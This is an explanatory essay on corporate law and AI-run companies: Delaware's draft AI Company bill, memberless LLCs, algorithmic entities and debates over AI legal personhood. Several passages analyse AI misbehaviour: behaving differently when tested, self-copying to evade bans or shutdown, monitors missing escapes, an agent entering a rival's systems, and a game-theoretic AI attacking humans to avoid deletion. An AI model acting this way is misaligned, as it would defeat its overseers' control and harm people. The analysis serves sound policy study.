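Delaware shareholders can generally remove a director with or without cause. A company can do the equivalent to an AI system by withdrawing its permissions or replacing it. This stops the harm if the company can manage without the system, and the supplier loses a customer. It is not known whether the prospect of removal would change the system's behaviour beforehand. Replacing the system achieves little if the new one runs on the same underlying model.

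A public record of each model's performance and incidents could work somewhat like a manager's reputation, which follows her to her next job. But a supplier can release a new version overnight, and the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new one. Test results may also be a poor guide, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at work. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网.

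No penalty deters much if the chance of detection is close to zero. Delaware law lets a company secure the loyalty of its officers and agents "by bond or otherwise", and a company could require its AI supplier to put up money that it would forfeit if the system betrayed the company. That would make the supplier more careful, but someone would still have to discover the betrayal.

### When funds let AI vote and sue

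Shareholders are the last check on a board. They elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and can sue. Many hold their shares through funds, and a fund with stakes in thousands of companies cannot have its staff study every vote. It could give an AI system its voting policy and let the system read every document and cast the fund's votes. Those votes would probably be better informed, and a small fund could be as thorough as a large one.

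But the funds' votes might also be much more alike. If three funds each own 15% of a company and use the same model, they may cast 45% of the shares the same way. With 85% of shares voting, that is a majority, so one model's view of a director could decide the election. Each fund's managers, who owe duties to their own savers, would also face the override dilemma. If they corrected the system often, they might vote worse, and if they never did, nobody would be supervising the votes.

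Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, most deals in which a director has a personal interest are safe from challenge on that ground if the shareholders with no personal interest in them approve them in an "informed, uncoerced" vote. A court might have to decide whether a fund's vote was informed if no human there had read the papers. It might also have to decide whether the vote was a real check if the same supplier's model had drafted the proposal for the company and assessed it for the fund.

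A claim over harm to a company belongs to the company, so shareholders sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. They must first demand that the board bring the claim, or set out specific facts that give reason to doubt the board could decide impartially whether to sue. AI could make those facts much easier to find. A system could compare years of board minutes with a company's accident reports, and a fund could do this for every company it holds shares in. Weak claims would also become easier to bring, and companies would use AI to answer them.

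Reading the minutes faster would not help if they showed only an orderly board receiving reassuring reports. A fund's system that brought only suits likely to make money would rarely bring a Caremark claim, because so few succeed. Yet the threat of those claims is one of the main reasons boards set up reporting systems.

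## Companies run by an AI agent with no human manager

Only a human being can owe the duties that keep directors careful. Since 2014, legal scholars have argued about whether someone could already set up an American company without such a person. In June 2026, a Delaware subcommittee drafted a bill for companies that have an owner but no human manager.

### An LLC without members

The older route uses the ordinary LLC, whose members can write almost any rules into its operating agreement, the contract that governs the company. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that existing law already allows this contract to require the company to do whatever a computer program decides. The program does not become a legal person, but it can act through the company, which is one.

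Shawn Bayern, who teaches law at Florida State University, restated the method in four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a program decides. She gives the company the computers and intellectual property that the program needs. Then she resigns as a member, which leaves the company with no owner. Such a company could run a chain of vending machines, pay people to restock them and keep a lawyer on retainer in case of lawsuits. The program need not be intelligent, and Bayern thought the technology of 2019 was good enough for a simple business such as reselling cloud computing.

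Critics mostly attack the last step, because many statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members. Under the Revised Uniform LLC Act, a model law that several states have adopted, this happens after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads the 90-day limit as a default that the founder can change in the operating agreement. New York's statute dissolves an LLC whenever it has no members, with some exceptions. Virginia's statute lets an LLC start without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave.

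The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that courts would not accept the scheme. New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replied that a definition cannot override the section on dissolution, which allows for periods without members. He also pointed out that a dissolved company continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years. A court would probably also learn about the company late. If the company had bought a house for $350,000 that was worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours found out, it is not obvious what a judge would gain by undoing the sale.

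A 90-day limit suggests that legislators expected a company to be without members only temporarily, which supports Scherer's view. But Bayern's argument needs to hold in only one state, because other states generally accept the internal arrangements of a company formed elsewhere.

Bayern also suggests two ways around the problem. The founder can form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then resign from both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never begins. Alternatively, she can keep human members but leave them powerless. In Bayern's example, a company has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random, and needs 990 of them to agree to any change. The founder pays 20 of them to always vote no, so no change can pass.

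### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, calls a company an algorithmic entity if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify the algorithm. LoPucki doubts that an LLC could survive without members but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work.

LoPucki also extended the argument to corporations. Delaware's exception for corporations without a board rules out an AI system as the board's replacement, but not an LLC. An algorithm that ran the LLC would therefore run the corporation too. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, which under its certificate has no board and is managed by an LLC. Delaware's Secretary of State issued the charter, but accepting a filing is not a ruling that the arrangement is valid, so the charter is weaker evidence than a court decision.

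Bayern saw few dangers in such companies, because an algorithm can already do most of the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki thinks removing the human makes a large difference, because even a very unscrupulous person would refuse to do some things, and the state can imprison her. A person is also hard to copy, but an algorithm can form a new company for as little as $70 and copy itself into it. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in all ten, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%.

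LoPucki's claim that such companies would be ruthless is less certain. He assumed that an algorithm lacks sympathy unless somebody programs it in, which describes hand-written software better than today's language models, whose developers train them to follow human values with mixed success. Bayern's willing collaborator may also be a weak safeguard if she never checks what the algorithm does. But LoPucki's points about punishment and copying don't depend on whether the algorithm is ruthless, and they become stronger as systems improve. In 2018 he put the cost of a computer able to run a business-capable version of IBM's Watson at $500,000 to $1 million, whereas anyone can now buy access to a more capable agent.

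LoPucki expected people to launch these companies for profit, charity, terrorism or curiosity, and sometimes to avoid liability. A founder who has given up control may be hard to convict of a crime that the algorithm commits later. One answer is in German law, which requires the owners of a GmbH to compensate the company for damage caused when they deliberately, or through gross negligence, let a person who may not be a director run it. It is unclear whether this covers an AI system, which is not a person in law.

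### Delaware's draft: one owner and an AI manager

In 2025 Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a joint resolution that gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft legislation, according to the State of Delaware's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was its main drafter.

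The Delaware draft is not yet a formal bill. On 30 October the AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). A month later it was still waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027, Fasken reported. The text may therefore change. It needs three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax.

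Under Section 81-401, an AIC has exactly one member, which can be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. At first, though, AICs could exist only inside a state-run trial, which accepts applications only from entities, not individuals. The manager is an AI agent, defined as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The agent does not become a legal person. The AIC owns the property and signs the contracts, and the agent acts for it. If the agent stops working, the member must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

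The draft closes the gaps that Bayern found, but it leaves an indirect route open. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, whatever its operating agreement says. Section 81-201 also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, so two of them cannot own each other directly. However, an AIC could own an ordinary Delaware LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC. The LLC could even be one of Bayern's LLCs with no humans in it. Applications must name an individual as a contact, and the officials who run the trial could refuse one with this structure, but only if they noticed it.

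### Capital and the owner's shield

The member's main duty is to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Under section 81-102, the AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, with enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft contains no figure.

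Liabilities here include contingent ones, which the company will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. The draft does not prescribe a method for valuing them, but a common one is to multiply the claim by the chance of losing. For example, suppose an AIC that buys ingredients for bakeries has assets of $5 million and debts of $3 million, its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than $500,000, and a customer is suing it for $2 million. If the chance of losing is 50%, the claim counts as $1 million, so the AIC needs more than $4.5 million in assets and passes. If the chance is 80%, the claim counts as $1.6 million, so the AIC needs more than $5.1 million and fails.

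The result matters because section 81-303 limits the member's liability. A member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, a court also cannot hold the member liable solely because the AIC was its instrument or agent, the usual arguments for holding an owner liable.

Even then, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include violations the member should have known were unlawful. It is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Under section 81-302, being a member does not protect it from liability for its own conduct, so a company that carelessly set up its agent could still face a negligence claim.

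Ann Lipton, a law professor, has questioned on the *Business Law Prof Blog* whether the new entity would protect its owners as intended. One problem is in the draft itself. Section 81-402 requires the member to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. If an AIC with $5 million lost a $20 million lawsuit, it would need at least another $15 million. Read literally, these sections let the winner of the lawsuit make the member pay that amount. But section 81-303 protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which rule prevails, and so whether the member had limited liability.

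### What the agent knows and intends

Because knowledge and intent are hard to establish for software, section 81-103 uses presumptions. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" it has. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences "reasonably foreseeable to an ordinarily prudent individual".

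For example, the agent might tell a bakery that its flour is organic when the supplier's certificate in its files shows otherwise. The bakery would not need an expert to prove what the model was "thinking". The presumptions cover the agent and the company but not the member, whose knowledge the bakery would still have to prove. The draft uses "presumed" here and "deemed" for facts in public filings, which suggests that an AIC could rebut the presumptions with evidence. It is unclear what evidence would be enough, and Fasken is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

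### Records, lawsuits and dissolution

Section 81-301 requires the agent to keep a signed record of every action it takes. During the trial and for at least two years after its participation ends, the member must keep the relevant business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs.

Later descriptions of the plan include stronger checks. State Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs, and Fasken describes limits coded into the agent that it must check before acting. Neither measure is in the June draft, so both would have to be added in a revised version or in rules made under the law.

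Under section 81-702, "only the member" may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. The AI agent therefore could not sue on its own initiative, though it could presumably instruct a lawyer to defend the AIC. Press accounts often get the rule on lawsuits wrong. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AI agent could file them, and WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* reported the same.

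This limit is sensible for a system that could draft thousands of claims a day, but it makes the member's duties hard to enforce. Under section 81-405 the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which normally fall on whoever manages a company. If the member breached them, only the member could sue on the AIC's behalf, unless a court had appointed a receiver or a trustee had taken over in bankruptcy. The draft lets creditors enforce the duty to contribute capital, but not the duties of loyalty and care.

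A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may, however, ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC under section 81-601. Grounds include too little capital, unlawful activities, business outside the company's stated purpose, and 30 days without an agent. The court can also choose a milder remedy.

### The sandbox committee

The state-run trial is a regulatory sandbox, in which officials let approved firms try something new under relaxed rules. It would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test, and the act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it. An AIC could deal only with other entities, not with consumers. It would first have to tell them what liability protections it has, when the test ends and that Delaware does not endorse it. Disputes over these deals would go to the Court of Chancery, which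 sits without a jury.

A committee with ten voting members decides which applicants to admit. Seven of the members are the Secretary of State, four people appointed by the governor and two appointed by the Secretary. The other three are the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. If the responsible agency agrees, the committee can exempt a participant from particular state laws and licensing rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law.

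The draft exempts the committee's decisions from Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally lets people challenge an agency in court, and bars any other appeal. The Secretary can also suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved without going to court if she has reasonable grounds to believe, for example, that it is harming the state's interests. The participant may appeal only to the committee, which she chairs. A business that had lost money to an AIC could sue for damages but could not appeal the decision to admit the AIC. It might not learn why the committee made that decision, because the application files would not be public records.

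### The case for the AIC

John Nay, chief executive of the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that companies run by AI agents will appear whatever legislators do. They say that giving the agent a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If no American state offers such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

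A creditor could pursue a claim more easily against an AIC than against an ordinary LLC run by an AI agent, because the AIC would have a registered name, a known owner, cash in the bank and a record of what the agent did. However, the sandbox is voluntary. Anyone who wants anonymity can still go offshore or use one of Bayern's structures, so officials would mostly be supervising firms that have little to hide.

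Both writers also have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry, and in September the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting, according to Delaware Public Media. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of Delaware's budget. Not counting filing fees, 20,000 AICs paying $1,000 a year each would add 1% to that sum, so the money would matter only if the AIC became permanent and popular.

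### Objections and replies

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answered that the state was trying to define "where exactly liability lands". The draft partly supports her. Anyone can already form an LLC, let an AI agent run it and have limited liability without meeting a capital test or keeping signed logs, so an owner who wanted only that protection would have little reason to apply for an AIC. But an AIC might also get exemptions from regulation, and its owner could be certain that it needs no human manager, whom a victim might otherwise sue for poor supervision.

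Hoffman's doubt about demand is harder to answer. Spotlight Delaware could not find out whether any large company had asked for the new form. In April, the investor Mark Cuban had suggested that a state let people incorporate with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a type of digital currency. Meyer replied online, "On it!"

Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that Delaware has "no overarching regulatory plan" for the damage these companies might do, and that nobody knows which ones the committee would admit. His concern became more pressing after July, when a swarm of agents in a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replied in comments to WHYY that the agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, while Delaware is proposing a legal one.

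The distinction is fair, but a fire code tells builders how to make the walls, whereas the June draft has no technical standard for containing an agent. Containment would depend on each applicant's plan and on rules the committee has yet to write. Norm Ai executives concede in a background paper that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable". Meyer himself described the plan as "some loose regulation because we're not really sure where this thing is going".

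Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" with no good policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks it would encourage companies to use riskier models. Zeberkiewicz answers that owners form any limited liability company to avoid automatic liability for its debts.

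How generous the shield is depends largely on the minimum capital, which nobody has set. An amount that suits a software company would be far too low for a chemical plant, and the draft bars AICs only from banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but doubted that any company would try it. Fasken reports that critics also ask whether riskier businesses should need more capital, insurance or a parent-company guarantee.

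The objection with the most political weight came from James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House oversight committee. In a letter to Meyer in late October, he wrote that the plan could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he also feared that hidden interests could use the rules to shut out competitors, and demanded by 9 November all documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs.

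Meyer noted that the letter had arrived just before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Griffith's reply was more substantive. She said her subcommittee had worked separately from the Secretary of State, had taken care to protect Delawareans and was proposing a controlled trial. That does not explain Norm Ai's role, which Patibanda-Sanchez's department had refused to discuss with WHYY. Comer may not be able to pursue the matter for long, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

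### A superintelligent manager

The drafters wrote these rules for agents whose mistakes a person could recognise afterwards. Several of the rules would work badly if the manager were superintelligent.

The agent of an AIC that trades in flour might rent nearly all the storage space in a region because it predicts that this will leave the small bakeries there short of flour eight months later and force them to sell their shops cheaply. An ordinarily prudent human being would not foresee this from a few warehouse leases, so the court would not presume that the agent intended it. The bakers would have to prove intent from the records of a system they could not understand.

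The presumption of knowledge, however, depends on what the agent itself can work out. The court would therefore presume that the AIC knew about the harm, but not that it intended the harm. A claim that required only knowledge might be too easy to win, since a superintelligent system "can derive" many facts that it never considered. The drafters could instead base the test on what a system of similar ability would have foreseen, though the court would probably need another AI system as the expert witness on that question.

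The sandbox also relies on each applicant being able to shut down its agent. The applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability" to do so, but the draft does not require a demonstration. Stopping an agent is easy while it runs only on the applicant's own computers, but much harder if it has rented computers elsewhere and copied itself, which is LoPucki's worry about algorithmic entities. AISI's sandbox tests suggest that a monitor might miss the escape. The Court of Chancery could dissolve the AIC in such a case, but that would end only the legal person, leaving the copies running and no company to sue.

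Even if the agent were shut down cleanly, the member would have to manage the business until it found a new agent. If the old agent had been running something that no human understood, the member might have to close the business.

The agent would probably estimate the company's contingent liabilities, because it would know the business best, and under section 81-406 it may also decide to pay profits out to the member. So the system that creates a risk would also judge how much money must stay in the company to cover it. Even an honest estimate might not help much. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the AIC will cause $50 billion of damage, multiplying the two gives a liability of $5 million. An AIC with $6 million could pass the test, keep its owner's liability shield and still leave its victims with almost nothing.

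The member might escape liability through ignorance, much as directors can under *Caremark*, because two of the exceptions to its liability shield depend on what it knew or should have known. The best reply to directors who plead ignorance is that they chose to rely on a system they could not follow. That reply would be weaker against the member, because Delaware would have approved that arrangement.

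Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a different design, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The A-corp would own the computing power and other resources that its AI systems need, so the systems controlling it would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. They argue that each A-corp would over time become a stable organisation with consistent goals, and would respond rationally to the threat of losing money in court.

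This approach does not depend on the owner understanding the agent, which is the weakest point of Delaware's draft. But it works only if the AI systems care enough about their resources for a fine to deter them, and a system that cared that much would also have a reason to resist shutdown by a court or its owner.

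## Arguments for and against legal personhood for AI

In every arrangement described so far, from Bayern's LLC to the A-corp, the legal person is a company that an AI system runs. A more direct step would be to give the system its own rights and duties. The American law professor Lawrence Solum considered the idea in 1992, and it has since become a political question. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a draft law for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents would own as well as run, with human shareholders optional, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). In a poll of American voters that month, 77% said AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood, according to Mark Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026).

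### A bundle of rights and duties

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties that come in many combinations, so the question of whether an AI system is a person need not have a yes-or-no answer. The bundle includes owning property, making contracts, suing, being liable for debts and crimes, being protected from violence, and not being somebody else's property. A ten-year-old, for example, is a legal person who may own a house but cannot sell it without an adult.

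Most natural persons acquire nearly all the rights and duties of legal personhood as they grow up. A juristic person, such as a company, has the commercial ones but cannot marry or vote. Some things have only a few, which amounts to partial personhood. In American maritime law, a shipyard with an unpaid repair bill can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner is abroad. But the ship cannot own anything or sue anyone. New Zealand's Whanganui River can go to court, but only through human guardians, and certain Indian temple deities own land and money that human managers look after.

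Legal persons have different combinations of rights and duties because those combinations serve different purposes. A ship can be sued so that creditors get paid, and a river is given legal status to protect it. So the useful question for an AI system is which rights and duties it should have, and what they are for.

Kurki's test for legal personhood is stricter than that of most legislatures. He thinks that only a being with value in itself, or a shared human project such as a company with several members, can normally hold rights against others, so he does not count rivers and temple idols as legal persons, even where the law declares them to be. He also thinks that having a few legal protections does not make something a person. If a parliament worried that household robots felt pain and banned cruelty to them, the robots would be like farm animals, which have some legal protection but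 are still property.

In business, Kurki would ask whether a system's debts are separate from its owner's, and whether anyone can overrule its decisions. A bank's trading software has no separate debts, because every trade is the bank's own. If the bank sets up a subsidiary under an AI manager, the debts are separate, but the bank can close the subsidiary at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with and could take back at will. Creditors could claim up to the value of the fund, but a slave who ran a thriving business with it was still not a person. The manager of a Delaware AIC would be in a similar position. If Bayern's LLC without members works, however, Kurki accepts that the AI system in charge becomes a legal person, because nobody can take the company away from it.

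### The practical case

In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, sorts the arguments for AI personhood into instrumental ones, that it would be useful, and inherent ones, that AI systems deserve it.

The instrumental argument for legal personhood starts from the responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no person meets the legal test for liability. Suppose an AI agent that books deliveries for the bakery chain finds an unexpected way into a rival's ordering system and wipes out a week of its orders. The developer could not have foreseen this and the bakery was not careless. If the agent were a legal person, the rival could sue it. The agent could also sign contracts in its own name, which would end disputes about whether it had exceeded its authority, and own the money to honour them and pay damages. Legislatures made companies legal persons for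 equally practical reasons, so they could do the same for AI.

Chesterman agrees that most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, but none is required to, and he thinks none should for now. He considers companies a poor precedent because a company consists of human beings and its decisions can be traced to them, whereas an AI system is something that humans make. Software does not need personhood to conclude contracts for its users either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, a deal that software concludes binds the person using it. A driverless car that owns nothing could not pay damages, and its manufacturer would have an incentive to direct victims' claims to the car.

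A legislature can require the car's maker or owner to set aside money for victims or buy insurance without making the car a legal person. The car could have its own money, and Solum suggested that an AI system might buy insurance, but somebody would still have to provide the money or pay the first premium. This is the weakest point in the instrumental case for personhood, because victims need compensation to be available but don't need the system itself to own the money.

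Matthew Scherer, who rejected Bayern's scheme, gave a different practical reason for considering AI personhood in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016). American manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, so a company that cannot predict what its system will learn after the sale has a reason to stop it from learning. Scherer thought that giving AI systems a separate legal existence might encourage their makers, as limited liability encourages investors. So far, liability has not been a strong deterrent, and developers now sell highly autonomous agents without any such protection. When a company hesitates to release a system it cannot predict, strict liability may also be working as intended.

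### The moral case

The inherent argument holds that the law owes protection to any being that matters in itself, and that a being matters because of a capacity, such as the ability to suffer, rather than its species or material. If an AI system has that capacity, refusing to recognise it as a legal person would repeat the injustice once done to slaves and married women. The legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White thought a refusal would be at best "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us", a line that appears in *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood.

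Most of the disagreement is about whether any AI system has the capacity that would justify legal personhood. Chesterman sees no evidence that one does. A machine that passes for human in conversation has shown that it can imitate people, and he thinks giving it legal standing for that would be like giving standing to an eloquent parrot. Courts have been cautious even about animals whose minds are much less in doubt. A New York court refused to free a chimpanzee, Tommy, because it held that rights go with duties, although infants have rights and no duties.

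In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue that even a conscious AI system might have the wrong kind of consciousness for natural personhood, which they say belongs to a single subject that lasts over time and has its own joys and pains. They argue that today's leading systems run more like swarms, with no enduring self to hold the rights. They also think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, because of how they are built. That is a judgement in a field without an agreed theory of consciousness, and the point about swarms would not apply to a system with one continuous memory and identity.

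Karsten Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that uncertainty about whether machines can feel is a reason to act. Treating a mindless machine as though it mattered wastes some money and effort, but treating a feeling one as a thing may cause suffering that nobody can undo. The comparison supports a rule against cruelty, which would do little harm if the machine turned out to feel nothing. It is much less convincing for property and contract rights, because a mindless system could use them against people, who might then be unable to take them back.

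Even if an AI system had moral worth, that would not justify giving it commercial rights. A newborn baby has as strong a moral claim as anyone but cannot sign a lease. If an AI system could suffer, the natural response would be to protect it, and Kurki's example of the robots shows that a legislature could do so without making it a legal person.

### What superintelligence would change

Chesterman concludes that neither argument is sufficient yet, but he does not rule out personhood for good. A system might one day act so independently that its conduct could not be attributed to any human being or company, and a legislature might then need to create a new kind of juristic person. A system might also show consciousness, emotion and moral responsibility, in which case refusing to recognise it could come to look like earlier exclusions from legal personhood. He worries more about enforcement.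 Licences, fines and shutdown orders work only if the state can compel obedience, and a superintelligent system might evade or manipulate the officials who issue them, in which case the question might become whether such systems recognise human law.

Waiting for this evidence becomes riskier as systems become more capable. A superintelligent system that stood to gain from personhood could probably pass any test of feeling that people devised, whether or not it felt anything. By the time nobody can trace a system's actions to a human, people may no longer be able to set conditions for recognising it as a legal person.

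Chesterman lists four options. States could reserve personhood for human beings and their institutions, as several American states have done. They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let AI systems act on behalf of people but never in their own name, which is close to the present law. Or they could agree on an international charter, so that no country changed the rules alone. A charter might matter in light of Argentina's proposal, since Chesterman expects that if one state recognised AI systems as persons, others would probably follow.

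### Property as a reason to keep the peace

The most developed argument for giving AI systems rights is that doing so would make humans safer, whether or not the systems have moral worth or create responsibility gaps. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers a system that reasons strategically, has goals somewhat different from its owner's, and has some chance of escaping control. Under present law, this system is property. Its owner will want to replace it with a more obedient one, and the state will help the owner if the system resists. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first.

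They describe the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. The numbers stand for how well each side does.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. The AI does better by attacking whether humans attack it (a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0) or leave it alone (5,000 instead of 3,000). Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The threat of punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

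A right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. Suppose humans may still make the AI work for them but have to treat it better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it prefer obeying. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could credibly promise to respect such a right as AI systems grew more capable.

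They therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. People and AI systems could then trade, perhaps computing time for a cancer drug, and each trade would leave both sides better off. In the game above, if trade added more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000, peace would be worth more than a surprise attack. A promise never to attack could not be enforced, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue over it. But thousands of small, enforceable contracts would give both sides something to lose by attacking.

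The change would not make peace certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0, so each side would also have to trust that the other prefers trade. The model also treats humanity as one player, but in practice a single company might decide to delete a system and leave everyone else to face the consequences. Companies that own AI systems would probably oppose the reform, because they would lose much of what they own.

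Superintelligence casts the most doubt on the premise that people will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a system can design 50 machine parts or inspect 100 bakeries, while a person can design one part or inspect ten bakeries. The system is better at both, but it gives up half a part for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only a tenth. Both gain if the system gives the person, say, a fifth of a part for each inspection.

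This shows that trade can be worthwhile even when one side is better at everything, but not that it is more worthwhile than taking the other side's land, power stations and computers. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They expect weaker systems to matter most in the short and medium term, and think that even some superintelligent ones might gain from trade. Their argument is therefore most persuasive for systems of roughly human ability and least persuasive for the most capable ones.

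### A company around the system

Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, wants to test limited rights for AI systems within ordinary company law. In his design, the AI system runs an operating company, which signs contracts, owns assets and can be sued. A human-controlled holding company owns the operating company, has a veto and can shut the system down. Auditors check the operating company every year, and it keeps secure logs of significant decisions. If it commits a crime, breaches human rights or takes up a prohibited activity such as weapons work, the system immediately loses its autonomy and the holding company takes over. Brensing says he is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

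The best reason to experiment with this plan is that it offers more human control than Bayern's LLC and the owner can reverse it. But the AI system gets only a *peculium* in Kurki's sense, so the plan shows how far company law can go without giving the system any personhood. The holding company that is supposed to bear the ultimate liability is also a limited company, so a victim could reach the human behind it only by persuading a court to pierce the corporate veil. The human with the veto would also face the same override dilemma as a company's directors.

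Opponents of AI rights will dislike the requirement that the operating company spend half of its net profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the "potential recognition of artificial entities". If the pilot became very profitable, an AI-run company would be paying for a campaign to give AI systems more rights.

### Electronic persons and the liability shield

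The European Parliament has already debated a version of the instrumental case. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed one. Brensing attributes the failure to vague criteria for which robots would qualify, weak safeguards, industry opposition and a lack of practical detail. In October 2020 the Parliament recommended that new liability rules start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

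Much of the opposition to AI personhood concerned who would escape liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017, according to Brensing, that it would work mainly as a liability shield. A manufacturer could give its robot a legal identity and very little money, then set it to dangerous work. If the robot hurt someone, the victim would have to sue the robot and could collect almost nothing. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, add that robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which in their view have mostly strengthened capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

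The weakness of this objection is that a manufacturer can already limit its liability by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with little money. A legislature that created AI persons could require them to hold enough capital and could keep the maker liable alongside them, so personhood would shield the maker only if the law were carelessly drafted. But if the maker has to pay anyway, the AI's personhood adds nothing for the victim. The instrumental case for personhood is therefore weak even if legislators draft carefully.

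### From a few rights to many

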